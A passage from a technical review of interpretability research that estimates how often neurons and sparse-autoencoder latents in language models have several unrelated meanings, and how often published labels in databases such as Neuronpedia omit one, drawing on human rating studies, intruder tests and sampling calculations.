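Artificial data avoids the problem of poor labels, because researchers know which concepts are present. Zhang and Wang generated activations from 128 concepts and trained 105 autoencoders on them. For each latent, they took its correlation with the best-matching concept and subtracted its correlation with the second-best. A small difference suggests that the latent doesn't favour one concept. Dominant latents had significantly smaller differences in 71 of the 105 autoencoders, including all 15 JumpReLU ones but only three of the 15 Gated ones. JumpReLU autoencoders may therefore be an exception on real models because of their high L0, while Gated autoencoders may really differ from the other types.

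They also tested whether latents behave as if they detect either of two concepts, a pattern that an incomplete label would hide. The activations of dominant latents had an average correlation of 0.62 with the best "either of two" combination, compared with 0.45 for the best single concept and 0.14 for the best "both at once" combination. For other latents, the figures were 0.36, 0.27 and 0.07. Dominant latents had higher correlations in all three cases, but the relative increase from the best single concept to the best "either of two" combination was only slightly larger for them than for other latents.

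A further measure is how reliably one concept is present when a latent fires. It is 0 if the concept is no more common than usual and 1 if the latent never fires without it. Across 210 autoencoders with 128 to 1,024 latents, the average was slightly but consistently lower for the dominant quarter (between 0.08 and 0.09) than for the rest (between 0.10 and 0.11).

This is also the most direct test of width, and greater width did not help. The average score for less dominant latents was 0.104 both with eight times as many latents as concepts and with equal numbers. All these scores are so low that the artificial dictionaries may be much more mixed than real ones, so the result may not carry over to language models.

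The evidence from larger models is mixed. Dominant latents scored lower on DAME in 75% of the Gemma Scope autoencoders tested for Gemma 2 9B, but in 41.7% of the autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, 50% for Qwen3-14B and 41.7% for Qwen3-32B. These figures count any deficit, however small, and chance alone would give about 50%, so the Qwen3 results show no sign of a general deficit.

### Latents that are active on a tenth of tokens

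The dominant quarter of a large dictionary contains thousands of latents, so its average is weak evidence about the few that are almost always active. Sun and colleagues studied *dense* latents, which they define as active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. About 100 of the 16,384 latents for layer 25 seem to be dense. Together they add at least 10 to that dictionary's L0, so they could strongly affect an undocumented rate weighted by use.

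Dense latents reflect directions in the layer's activations and are not just a fault of training. When Sun and colleagues removed those directions from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, it learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents had no such effect. Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair represents the two ends of one line, like the positive and negative poles of a neuron.

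Several kinds have a describable role:

| Kind | What the latents track |
|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text |
| Meaningful words | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token |
| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token, some of which regulate how uncertain the prediction is |
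| Principal component | the direction in which activations vary most |
| Context-binding | whichever topic is current in the text |

Some of these roles would be easy to miss from activating excerpts. Excerpts for an alphabet latent might have nothing obvious in common, because the shared letter is in the next token. A labeller could easily report several meanings, or invent a vague one, for a latent with a single simple function.

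Context-binding latents are the hardest to count. A pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of a pair while the model continued a text, then asked a language model which latent's activating examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the answer was unclear in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts.

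Grouping excerpts by subject would give such a latent a new sense for almost every document. A label like "one of the two main topics of the current text" might cover all of these as a single sense. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these latents track some general property that people find hard to recognise, in which case neither count would be right.

Researchers have explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of several sparse concepts. If so, a short label for one of these mixtures would omit some of its unrelated meanings, but no one has yet found a way to distinguish them from latents with a single, constantly relevant function.

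## What human readers find when they inspect units

The obvious way to tell a noisy mixture from a latent with one obscure function is to have someone read the texts that activate the unit. Several research groups have done this with samples of neurons or latents. Most wanted to know whether the units were interpretable, though, and a unit with two senses can still be interpretable.

### Blind scoring of neurons and latents

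In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared neurons and latents from a one-layer language model. One author scored a random sample of both without knowing which units were neurons. The latents came from a dictionary of 4,096, excluding those that never or almost never fired.

To avoid relying on top examples, Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. The annotator interpreted each unit as a whole and then scored intervals separately against that interpretation, covering 412 intervals from 162 units.

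| What the annotator rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens that the unit makes more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those don't fit, whether the unit affects them clearly less | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because a unit with full marks on the third item can't earn the point for the fourth. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median interval for latents scored 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Stronger activations fitted the interpretations better than weaker ones.

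The difference is very large, but it comes from one annotator and one tiny model. The scores also don't give the share of units with several senses, $P(S)$, for either group. An annotator could label the latent for Socrates and Los Angeles "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" and give it full marks for confidence and fit. It might lose a point or two for specificity, which would leave it at about the median for latents. Likewise, a neuron that scores 0 could have a dozen senses or a single one that the annotator didn't recognise.

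Sampling the whole activation range doesn't guarantee a low score for an incomplete interpretation. If Los Angeles appeared only in the weakest interval and the annotator wrote "mentions of Socrates", that interval would lose the five points for activating tokens but could still score 9.

### Approving two senses and rejecting one

Bricken and colleagues also studied a few units closely, including a latent that responds to DNA sequences. The neuron with the largest weight in that latent's direction has no DNA among its top examples. DNA makes up only a tiny part of what activates the neuron whose activations best match the latent's. A reader could explain the top examples of either neuron well without learning about DNA.

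A label can cover a subject without naming it. For example, the neuron that best matches the latent for Arabic script responds to a mixture of languages other than English, with Arabic as a small part. The label "text in other languages" would cover Arabic even if the reader who wrote it had seen no Arabic examples.

Weak activations can also be mistaken for a second sense. To check the DNA latent, Bricken and colleagues wrote a program that detects strings made of the letters A, C, G and T. In the examples they displayed, the latent sometimes fired where the program found no DNA. In all but two of these cases, the text did contain DNA, but the program missed it because of something like the space in "TGG AGT".

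Readers can also make the opposite mistake, rejecting a latent that has one sense because its activating tokens have nothing obvious in common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) describes a latent that fires on a repeated word if "board" followed that word the first time. It would fire on "black" in a text that had already mentioned a blackboard, and on different words in other texts. A list of those words would seem to show unrelated senses, but the model predicts "board" after each of them.

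They tested whether this latent fired on any repeated sequence, or whenever the model expected "board", and neither explanation fit. On random repeated text, it fired only where "board" had followed the first time. It didn't fire on a sentence about fingernails on a chalkboard, cut off after "chalk", until they added an earlier mention of a chalkboard. Its strong activations were highly specific to the pattern, but many weak ones didn't seem to fit it. They attribute these exceptions to near misses that their checking program didn't detect, a dictionary with too few latents, and interference from superposition.

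This kind of investigation can distinguish one obscure sense from several unrelated ones, but it takes far more work than the quick verdicts that the larger studies rely on.

### Rating latents from different autoencoders

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) used raters to compare Gated autoencoders with ordinary ReLU ones. Five people rated 150 latents for Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 for Gemma-7B. The latents came from attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream at several depths.

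Raters saw the latents in random order and didn't know which type of autoencoder each came from. They also didn't know each latent's layer or place in the model, except that a technical problem led them to rate Gemma's attention latents separately. They answered yes, maybe or no to whether there was an explanation for each latent's behaviour, particularly on its highest activating examples.

With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, Gated latents averaged 0.13 points higher (90% interval 0 to 0.26). The researchers concluded that the two types were at least comparable. The difference was clearer for MLP outputs (0.40, interval 0.18 to 0.63) and close to zero elsewhere. The MLP result comes from one of several breakdowns, so it is weaker evidence than it would be alone.

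The study can't show how often units have several senses. Raters would have been correct to answer "yes" for a unit whose top examples were all about Socrates, even if Los Angeles appeared in lower-ranked ones. Dunefsky and colleagues' blind reading of transcoder and autoencoder latents has the same limitation because it used only top examples. Raters also seemed to apply different standards, though these are hard to compare because each person read different latents. They would probably disagree more if they also had to decide whether two patterns were related.

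In a later study, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the same group asked raters a more useful question: whether each latent was "mostly monosemantic", judging from examples across its whole activation range. The latents came from 81 autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, each with about 131,000 latents. The autoencoders covered three designs (Gated, Top-K and JumpReLU), three layers, three places in each layer, and L0 values near 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each judged one latent from every autoencoder in random order, without knowing its design, for a total of 405 ratings.

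All three designs received similar mixtures of yes, maybe and no ratings. With 135 ratings per design, a difference of around 10 percentage points between two designs could go undetected. The paper gives the shares in a chart and describes them only as similar.

Even exact shares wouldn't be estimates of $P(S)$, because the share of "no" answers could be higher or lower than the share of latents with several senses. It could be lower because the word "mostly" allows a rater to approve a latent with a rare second sense. It could be higher because a rater may also answer "no" after seeing no pattern, and the study doesn't separate those answers from the ones given for several senses. Recording the reason for each "no" would have fixed the second problem with almost no extra work.

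The sample also provides little information about heavily used latents. *Jumping Ahead* reports that fewer than 0.06% of latents were active on more than 10% of tokens. At that rate, a random sample of 405 latents would contain about 0.2 of them on average. Human ratings of random samples may therefore describe a typical latent well, but they usually miss the latents that could dominate the undocumented rate when it is weighted by use.

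### Latents and heads in attention layers

Kissane and colleagues applied a stricter standard. Two of them jointly inspected 30 randomly chosen latents from each of 14 autoencoders for attention layers, leaving out latents that almost never fired. For each latent, they saw the top 20 examples, random examples from lower ranges, the earlier tokens it drew on, and the next tokens it made more likely. The information about tokens helps with cases like the "board" latent.

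To count as interpretable, a latent had to show a clear pattern, such as one that appeared in all 20 top examples and throughout the random ones. The two raters weren't blind. They also worked together, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently.

| Autoencoder | Interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 4 | 97% | 83–100% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 60% | 41–77% |
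| GPT-2 Small, all 12 layers | 80% | 76–84% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 66% | 47–83% |
| A two-layer model, second layer | 83% | 65–94% |

The interval for all of GPT-2 Small comes from pooling its 12 samples, which total about 360 latents. Layers 4 and 8 are among the best and worst of the 12.

Kissane and colleagues consider it an error to approve a polysemantic latent, so they presumably rejected any latent in which they noticed unrelated patterns. If so, these figures imply that they noticed several senses in at most 20% of GPT-2 Small's attention latents (interval 16 to 24%). For Gemma-2B, the maximum is 34% (interval 17 to 53%).

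The two careful readers noticed a second sense in at most 20% of the latents. The share could be far lower, because some of the rejected latents probably had no visible pattern. Some approved latents may have had a rare second sense that appeared in neither the top 20 nor the random examples.

Attention heads are the only units for which Kissane and colleagues separately counted how many had several meanings. Heads are the parallel parts of an attention layer, and each moves information between tokens in its own way. For each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, they found the ten latents that depended on it most and checked whether all ten were closely related, which was true for only 14 heads. The other 130, or 90%, seem to do at least two different tasks.

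The raters inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, so this figure has no sampling error for that model. If the heads were a random sample from a larger population, the confidence interval would be roughly 84 to 94%. The raters' judgement is a larger source of uncertainty, because a single odd latent among the ten is enough to count a head as having several tasks, and the raters may have missed an abstract pattern that connected all ten.

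The researchers confirmed one case without using latents. One head in layer 10 appeared both to copy digits from earlier in a text and to help complete the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. The researchers wrote test texts for each task and removed the layer's heads one at a time. Removing this head reduced performance the most on both tasks.

The 90% figure can't be used as an estimate for neurons or latents, because a head in GPT-2 Small produces 64 numbers for each token and so has room for many tasks without superposition, while a neuron or latent produces only one. But the method of counting would transfer well, because the readers looked at a fixed number of items for each head and recorded whether the items were related, which is much closer to $P(S)$ than a verdict on interpretability is.

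### Finding the odd one out

Some latents may have a meaning that people can recognise but can't easily put into words. Paulo and Belrose (2026) therefore assess latents without written explanations in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They call a latent interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from those that don't.

In the main task, intruder detection, the reader sees five excerpts of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent being tested, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not that one. The four have their active tokens marked, and the intruder has a similar number of random tokens marked. The reader has to pick the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

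Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents, usually with 10 to 20 sets of excerpts for each. The latents came from autoencoders for the MLP outputs of four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. The program mixed the latents together and hid how strongly the excerpts activated them. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven.

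A second sense affects this test more than one might expect, because four excerpts are so few. Suppose a reader recognises every sense and picks whichever excerpt matches none of the others, guessing if there are several. With three excerpts about Socrates and one about Los Angeles, the Los Angeles excerpt looks as out of place as the intruder. With two of each, the intruder is the only one without a partner. If the second sense accounts for a share $s$ of the activating excerpts, the reader's expected accuracy is

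$$1 - 2s(1-s)\big[1-2s(1-s)\big]$$

At $s = 0.2$ this is 78%, and it never falls below 75%. More senses would lower it further.

| Equally common senses | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 29% |

Intruder detection is therefore much more sensitive to whether a unit has several senses than the sort evaluation, which units with five senses can still pass easily. But its scores can't be converted into numbers of senses, because a latent with one obscure sense could also score 56%, and a reader might sometimes spot an intruder only because its marks fall in odd places. Scores for single latents are also rough. With 15 sets of excerpts, a latent with two equal senses would score above 80% about a quarter of the time.

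The 2025 preprint of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* makes it clearer that the four activating excerpts also come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range. If Socrates activates the latent strongly and Los Angeles weakly, a set of excerpts will usually contain only one of the two, and the latent could get a perfect score at every activation strength. The test therefore can't measure how often latents have several senses, and it is least likely to detect senses that are missing from the top examples.

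### Agreement between people and models

Models could take this test on far more latents than people can, if their scores agree with human ones. On the same 105 latents, the rank correlation between the human scores and Claude Sonnet 3.5's was 0.83. Two people both scored 40 latents, with only three to five sets of excerpts each, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. People usually did better than Claude, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on patterns too complicated for people to see. Smaller models were less reliable, and Llama 3.1 8B's scores had a correlation of only 0.52 with the human scores.

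High agreement means people and models find the same latents easy or difficult, but it isn't evidence that they would agree on how many senses a latent has, because neither reported that number.

Their second task, example embedding scoring, needs no reader. A small embedding model turns excerpts into vectors, and the program checks whether a new activating excerpt $q^+$ is closer to $N$ other activating excerpts $e_i^+$ than to $N$ non-activating ones $e_i^-$:

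$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i \cos(q^+, e_i^+) - \sum_i \cos(q^+, e_i^-)\right)$$

It does the reverse for a new non-activating excerpt and combines the results into an AUC. These scores correlated at 0.78 with human accuracy at finding intruders. Before Paulo and Belrose trained the embedding model for the task, the correlation was 0.42, probably because the model didn't process the marks around active tokens correctly.

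The average in this formula is a weakness for counting senses. Suppose two excerpts have a similarity of 0.8 if they share a sense and 0.1 otherwise. If a fifth of the activating excerpts mention Los Angeles, a new excerpt about Los Angeles has an average similarity of 0.24 to the activating excerpts and 0.1 to the non-activating ones. The new excerpt passes even though four-fifths of the activating excerpts are about something else.

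Scores for written labels are a poorer guide to human recognition. Detection scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human accuracy, while fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77. People can apparently recognise what some latents respond to even when those latents' labels score low on detection.

### Comparing strong and weak activations

Paulo and Belrose also ran a version of the intruder task that bears more directly on hidden senses. In this version, all five excerpts activate the latent, but one comes from a different tenth of its activation range. If a latent responds the same way throughout its range, the judge should do no better than chance. Llama 3.1 70B judged about 3,700 latents.

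When four excerpts came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, the judge found the odd one 51% of the time. With four weak excerpts and one strong one, it succeeded about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off. For any given latent, weak activations might have a different sense, or they might be less clear cases of the same one.

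The asymmetry favours the second possibility. If strong activations were all about Socrates and weak ones all about Los Angeles, the judge would find one Socrates excerpt among four about Los Angeles as easily as one Los Angeles excerpt among four about Socrates. The low figure of 13% fits better if weak excerpts have little in common and the strong one looks like the most typical of the five, so the judge picks one of the others.

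This gives a rough upper limit on how common one kind of second sense is. If the judge always detected a clean change of meaning between the strongest and weakest tenths, at most about 13% of these latents could have one. If it detected only 70% of such changes, the limit would be about 19%. Senses that share the weakest tenth with other material, or that occur at the same strength as the main sense, could be more common. To find out how common they are, people would have to sort excerpts from each latent's whole range into related and unrelated groups. PRISM's human check came close, but it covered only eight units, and a program had already done the sorting.

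## What checks of public label databases find

Finding a meaning that a unit's published label omits requires comparing the label with the texts that activate the unit. Three large public databases make this possible. Most checks of these databases have tested whether labels are accurate, but an accurate label can still be incomplete.

### The databases

In 2023, Bills and colleagues released one short label, written by GPT-4, for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They warned that a neuron might represent many distinct concepts and be impossible to describe briefly.

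Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the research organisation Transluce. Each neuron has one label for its positive activations and one for its negative activations. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidates for each label from 10 to 20 top examples. A program then kept the candidate that best predicted activations on 20 other top examples and five random excerpts. This selection favours a label with two senses if both appear among the top examples, but it can't reward a label for including a sense that activates the neuron only weakly.

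On 100 random neurons, these labels scored slightly higher than a human expert's (0.61 against 0.55). But the expert, one of the authors, worked from the same top examples and revised each label to raise its score. Both sets of labels would omit any sense that doesn't appear in those examples, so the comparison is weak evidence that either set is complete.

The third database, Neuronpedia, covers latents from sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Its *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million MLP neurons in ten models. The database's labels come from many sources, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude and Gemini models, and users can add their own explanations and vote on them.

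A unit on Neuronpedia can have several labels, although *SAGE* describes the site as giving only one per latent. Several labels don't necessarily cover several senses. For one latent, Neuronpedia stores "references to neurons in brain-related contexts" and "references to neurons and their characteristics", which mean nearly the same thing. Some other labels, such as "gather" and "letter u", are too short to include a second sense.

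The text used to produce the labels also limits which senses they can include. For one Llama 3.1 8B dictionary, Neuronpedia lists 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A latent active on 0.01% of tokens would fire about 315 times in this text. A sense that occurs once in ten million tokens would have about a 73% chance of not appearing.

### Four faults in a label

EleutherAI illustrates how a label can be too broad or too narrow with a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The table lists two other faults.

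| Fault | Example of a label | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "cooking terms" | cooking terms don't activate the latent |
| Too broad | "the word *stop*" | it also covers "bus stop" |
| Too narrow | "*stop* after *don't*" | it leaves out "won't stop" |
| Missing an unrelated sense | "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" | the latent also activates on names of rivers |

Only the last fault leaves a sense undocumented. A label can have more than one fault, and whether it counts as too narrow or as missing a sense depends on whether a reader considers the omitted texts related to the label.

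Texts written to match a label can show that the label is wrong or too broad. Finding a missing meaning requires text that activates the neuron or latent but that the label doesn't cover. Even then, the label may just be too narrow, rather than omitting a separate meaning.

### Error rates in OpenAI's neuron labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether neurons activate on all the text their OpenAI labels describe, and only on that text. They randomly sampled 300 of the about 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's own test, so the sample represents only the best-scoring 0.6% of the database.

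For each label, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. Precision was the share of label-matching sentences that activated the neuron. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered it. Recall was the share of all activating test sentences that the label covered. They checked the generated data by hand and removed incorrect and ambiguous sentences.

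Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. About a third of the sentences that matched a label didn't activate its neuron, and the labels covered about half of the sentences that activated their neurons. These results barely correlated with OpenAI's scores (−0.1), so among these top-scoring labels, a higher score didn't indicate a more accurate label.

The test measures recall on both corpus sentences and sentences written to match the label, so the recall figure doesn't mean that a label covers half of a neuron's activations in ordinary text. Suppose 13 of the written sentences activate the neuron, and the label covers none of the corpus sentences that do. If there are 13 such corpus sentences, recall is 13/26, or 50%. If there are 39, recall for the same neuron and label is 13/52, or 25%. The test also counts any activation above zero, however weak.

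Huang and colleagues read 100 labels that failed to cover some activating text. In at least six cases, the neuron responded to the opposite of what the label described. For example, a neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" also responded to words like "drastic" and "enormous". That label is too narrow, but it doesn't omit an unrelated sense, because "words for the size of something" would cover both groups.

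Another neuron, labeled "days of the week", also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and sometimes failed to respond to days without "on" before them. Both results might be explained by a neuron that responds to certain names after "on". If so, the label is too broad because it includes days without "on" before them, and too narrow because it leaves out the other names.

In most of the error cases, however, the text was unrelated to the label but formed a coherent concept of its own. This is the clearest evidence from any of these checks that stored labels omit unrelated senses, though Huang and colleagues don't give an exact count of such cases.

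If the average recall is 0.50, at least half of the 300 labels must miss something, because a label that misses nothing has a recall of 1. If most of those labels omit an unrelated sense, then more than a quarter of all 300 do. This estimate is rough because it assumes that "the majority of error cases" refers to labels rather than individual errors, and that the 100 labels that were read were typical of those with misses. Neither assumption is certain. Some of the omitted concepts may also appear only at very weak activations.

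Vague wording makes the faults harder to tell apart. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". One neuron's label is "mentions of pizza and related food items". If that neuron also responded to pasta, readers might disagree about whether the label was complete or too narrow.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels could identify neurons that affect a model's answers. On most tasks, changing neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as changing random ones. This is a serious problem for anyone using the labels to edit a model, but it isn't evidence that the labels omit second meanings, because a concept can be spread across so many neurons that changing a few has little effect.

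### Regenerated labels in SAGE

In the labelling method from *SAGE*, GPT-5 proposes several explanations from a latent's top examples, writes texts to test them, and accepts, revises or rejects each one based on how strongly the texts activate the latent. The final label can combine several accepted explanations, so it can include unrelated senses.

The evaluation covers 120 latents, ten chosen at random from each of four layers in three models. The Qwen3-4B latents come from transcoders. The baseline is called "Neuronpedia", but GPT-5 wrote new labels for it from the same top examples. The experiment therefore compares two labelling methods and doesn't measure how often Neuronpedia's stored labels are wrong.

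Generative accuracy is the share of texts written from a label that activate the latent at more than half its highest activation in the original examples. Predictive accuracy is the label's simulation score (the correlation between predicted and actual activations) on other excerpts. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Model | Generative, baseline | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, baseline | Predictive, SAGE |
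|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Generative accuracy rose most in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, from 0.12 to 0.67, which suggests that the baseline labels there were often wrong or too broad. Generative accuracy, like generation scoring, doesn't fall when a label omits a sense. A missing sense could lower predictive accuracy, which rose much less in that layer, from 0.52 to 0.68.

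The published examples mostly correct labels that were too broad:

- The baseline label for one latent refers to negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE found that it responds to "can't" but not to "won't" or "don't".
- A label about land-based habitats and animals became one about the word "terrestrial".
- A label about Java exceptions became one about the specific error name "IllegalArgumentException".

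A fourth latent responds to code that coordinates parallel tasks. SAGE presents it as polysemantic, but the added part of its label only lists ordinary uses of "lock" that don't activate it. None of these four examples adds an unrelated meaning.

A better candidate among the additional examples is a Qwen transcoder latent that responds to "amnesty" and also to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". The letters "mst" may connect the last three, but "amnesty" doesn't contain them, and "hamster" and "Amsterdam" do yet reportedly don't activate the latent. These look like two senses, though a single rule might still explain all the results. *SAGE* doesn't give the baseline label, so we can't tell whether ordinary labelling would have missed one. It also doesn't report how many of the 120 latents had several unrelated explanations.

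### Stored labels in SAEExplainer

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini, with labels on the site by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also trained their own model to write labels directly from a latent's output direction. The tests covered 300 latents in each of two layers of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B.

The first column below shows generative accuracy, where success again means more than half of the highest known activation. The second shows the share of labels for which matching texts activated the latent more than unrelated texts did. Both are averages over the six layers. The last column comes from a smaller test with three people.

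| Label writer | Matching texts that activate strongly | Labels whose texts beat unrelated ones | Correct human choices out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (default) | 27% | 57% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5 | 41% | 71% | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 68% | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 49% | 74% | 43.7 |

For 43% of the default labels, texts that matched the label activated the latent no more than unrelated texts did. Many of these labels must be wrong or far too broad, though some may be correct for latents that activate only on a very specific phrase. The rate is high enough to matter to anyone who relies on the default labels, but it doesn't measure how often labels omit a second meaning.

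In the human test, people read a label and two texts with similar meanings, only one of which activated the latent, and chose which one it was. Guessing would give 25 correct answers out of 50. If people knew the answer for a share $k$ of the latents and guessed the rest, they would get $25 + 25k$ right, so a score of 31 implies that they could tell from the default label only 24% of the time. A missing sense could explain some failures, since a text about Los Angeles wouldn't fit the label "mentions of Socrates". But because the two texts were similar, the test mainly detects labels that are too broad to distinguish them.

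The two cases that He and colleagues discuss in detail also involve breadth, since their new labels narrow the old ones without adding an unrelated meaning. Latent 1943 in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B has a default label about web development and programming instructions, while the new label refers specifically to the Dart programming language. Latent 31936 in layer 15 of Llama has a GPT-5 label about third-person verbs ending in "-s", while the new label refers to film titles containing "Hates".

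A text written to match the new Llama label activated the latent at 12.44, while the highest value among Neuronpedia's stored examples was 2.97. For the Gemma latent, the figures were 135.5 and 80.6. If the scales are the same, the stored examples didn't include anything close to the strongest possible activation, and they could be missing other senses for the same reason.

Training a model to write labels that produce strong activations won't necessarily reveal second meanings. He et al. reward a label for the highest activation among four matching texts, so omitting a weaker sense doesn't lower the reward. They acknowledge that optimising for maximum activation can narrow a label's meaning, so a label could become more accurate about one sense and omit another.

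### Second meanings found by chance

People sometimes notice meanings that a label omits. Choi and colleagues report that some "bible" neurons in Llama activate on text unrelated to the Bible, and they suggest superposition as a possible cause. A comment on Neuronpedia describes a unit that fires most strongly on measurements but also on colours, and another calls a neuron a "polysemantic mess". Such comments can't show how often labels omit meanings, because people are more likely to comment on units that puzzle them.

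The evidence for extra senses of neuron 3815 in GPT-2 XL is similarly incomplete. Latent 17,491 in a GPT-2 Small autoencoder is a better-documented example. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found it while investigating the model's mistakes in completing sentences where one person gives an object to another. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255.

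Latent 17,491 activated strongly on "the keys" and hardly at all on the other objects. Neuronpedia stores two labels for it, one by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4o-mini. Both concern cryptographic keys, and neither covers physical keys. The GPT-4o-mini label had an average score of 96 out of 100.

Whether this counts as an undocumented sense depends on the rule used for *bank* earlier. The labels omit a sense if physical and cryptographic keys count separately, but are only too narrow if the latent represents the word "keys". The latent makes tokens such as "stroke", "chain" and "binding" more likely, and these could complete "keystroke", "keychain" and "keybinding". Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi associate these tokens with cryptography, but they seem to fit the word "key" better.

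Someone who relied on the label alone could easily have accepted the wrong explanation for the model's mistakes. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected that the model made them because it confused physical keys with cryptographic ones. But when they removed the latent's contribution, accuracy on the keys sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the latent didn't explain the failures.

### Labels written by people

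Labels written by people are also often incomplete or imprecise. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (May 2026), McCann reanalysed 722 labels that researchers had written for latents in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The researchers had added optional notes to 70 of the labels, and McCann found hedging words such as "mostly", "mainly", "sometimes", "includes" or "except" in 39 of these notes.

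The 5.4% figure (39 of 722) isn't a minimum for the share of labels that omit an unrelated sense, because a hedge may instead mark an exception or a restriction. For instance, one note on a "plural nouns" latent reads "mainly in PPs [prepositional phrases], object position. not sure if spurious", which suggests that the label is too broad. None of the 39 notes may describe an unrelated sense.

The 5.4% figure also doesn't estimate how often latents carry second meanings. The other 652 latents have no notes, and their annotators may have seen second meanings without recording them or may never have looked for any. The latents also don't appear to be a random sample of their dictionaries, since many of the most common labels concern singular and plural nouns or the verbs that agree with them. The total of 722 doesn't quite match McCann's counts of 470 latents for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, which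 would leave 746 after removing the one duplicate he mentions.

McCann mainly examines labels shared by many latents. The 722 latents have only 235 distinct labels, and 101 latents are labelled "plural nouns". Sharing a label is a different problem from omitting a second meaning, because a shared label could describe everything that activates each latent and still fail to distinguish between them. But the labels average only three words, which leaves little room to record a second meaning if a latent has one.

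### What a random sample could show

No one in the works reviewed here took a random sample of stored labels, read texts from each unit's whole activation range, and counted the labels that omitted an unrelated sense. Huang and colleagues came closest, but they read only labels with known misses and didn't report that count. Anyone could draw a suitable sample, because Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* describes public access to its labels and activations.

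Even a sample with no missing senses would leave some uncertainty. If a share $p$ of labels omit a sense, the chance of finding none in a random sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper limit:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a check of 40 labels found none that omit a sense, the upper limit on the share that do would be 7.2%. A database of a million labels could therefore still contain about 70,000 that omit one. The table gives limits for other sample sizes, and 95% intervals for samples in which a tenth of the labels omit a sense.

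| Labels in the sample | Upper limit if none omits a sense | Interval if 10% omit a sense |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 3–24% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5–18% |
| 400 | 0.7% | 7–13% |

These figures assume that readers notice every missing sense. If they notice only half, finding none in 40 labels would still be consistent with a rate of about 14%. Readers would also need many excerpts for each unit to catch rare senses.

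The same sample could be used to estimate all three quantities defined earlier, but with different precision. Suppose readers examine 100 units, find that 20 have several unrelated senses, and judge that 15 of those 20 labels omit one. The undocumented rate is 15%, with an interval of 9 to 24%. The estimate of $P(M \mid S)$ is 75%, with a much wider interval of 51 to 91% because it is based on only 20 units.

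Researchers could estimate the share of units whose labels omit a second meaning by checking labels drawn at random. To weight that estimate by how often each unit fires, they could instead draw random activations from a large body of text and check the label of the unit behind each one.

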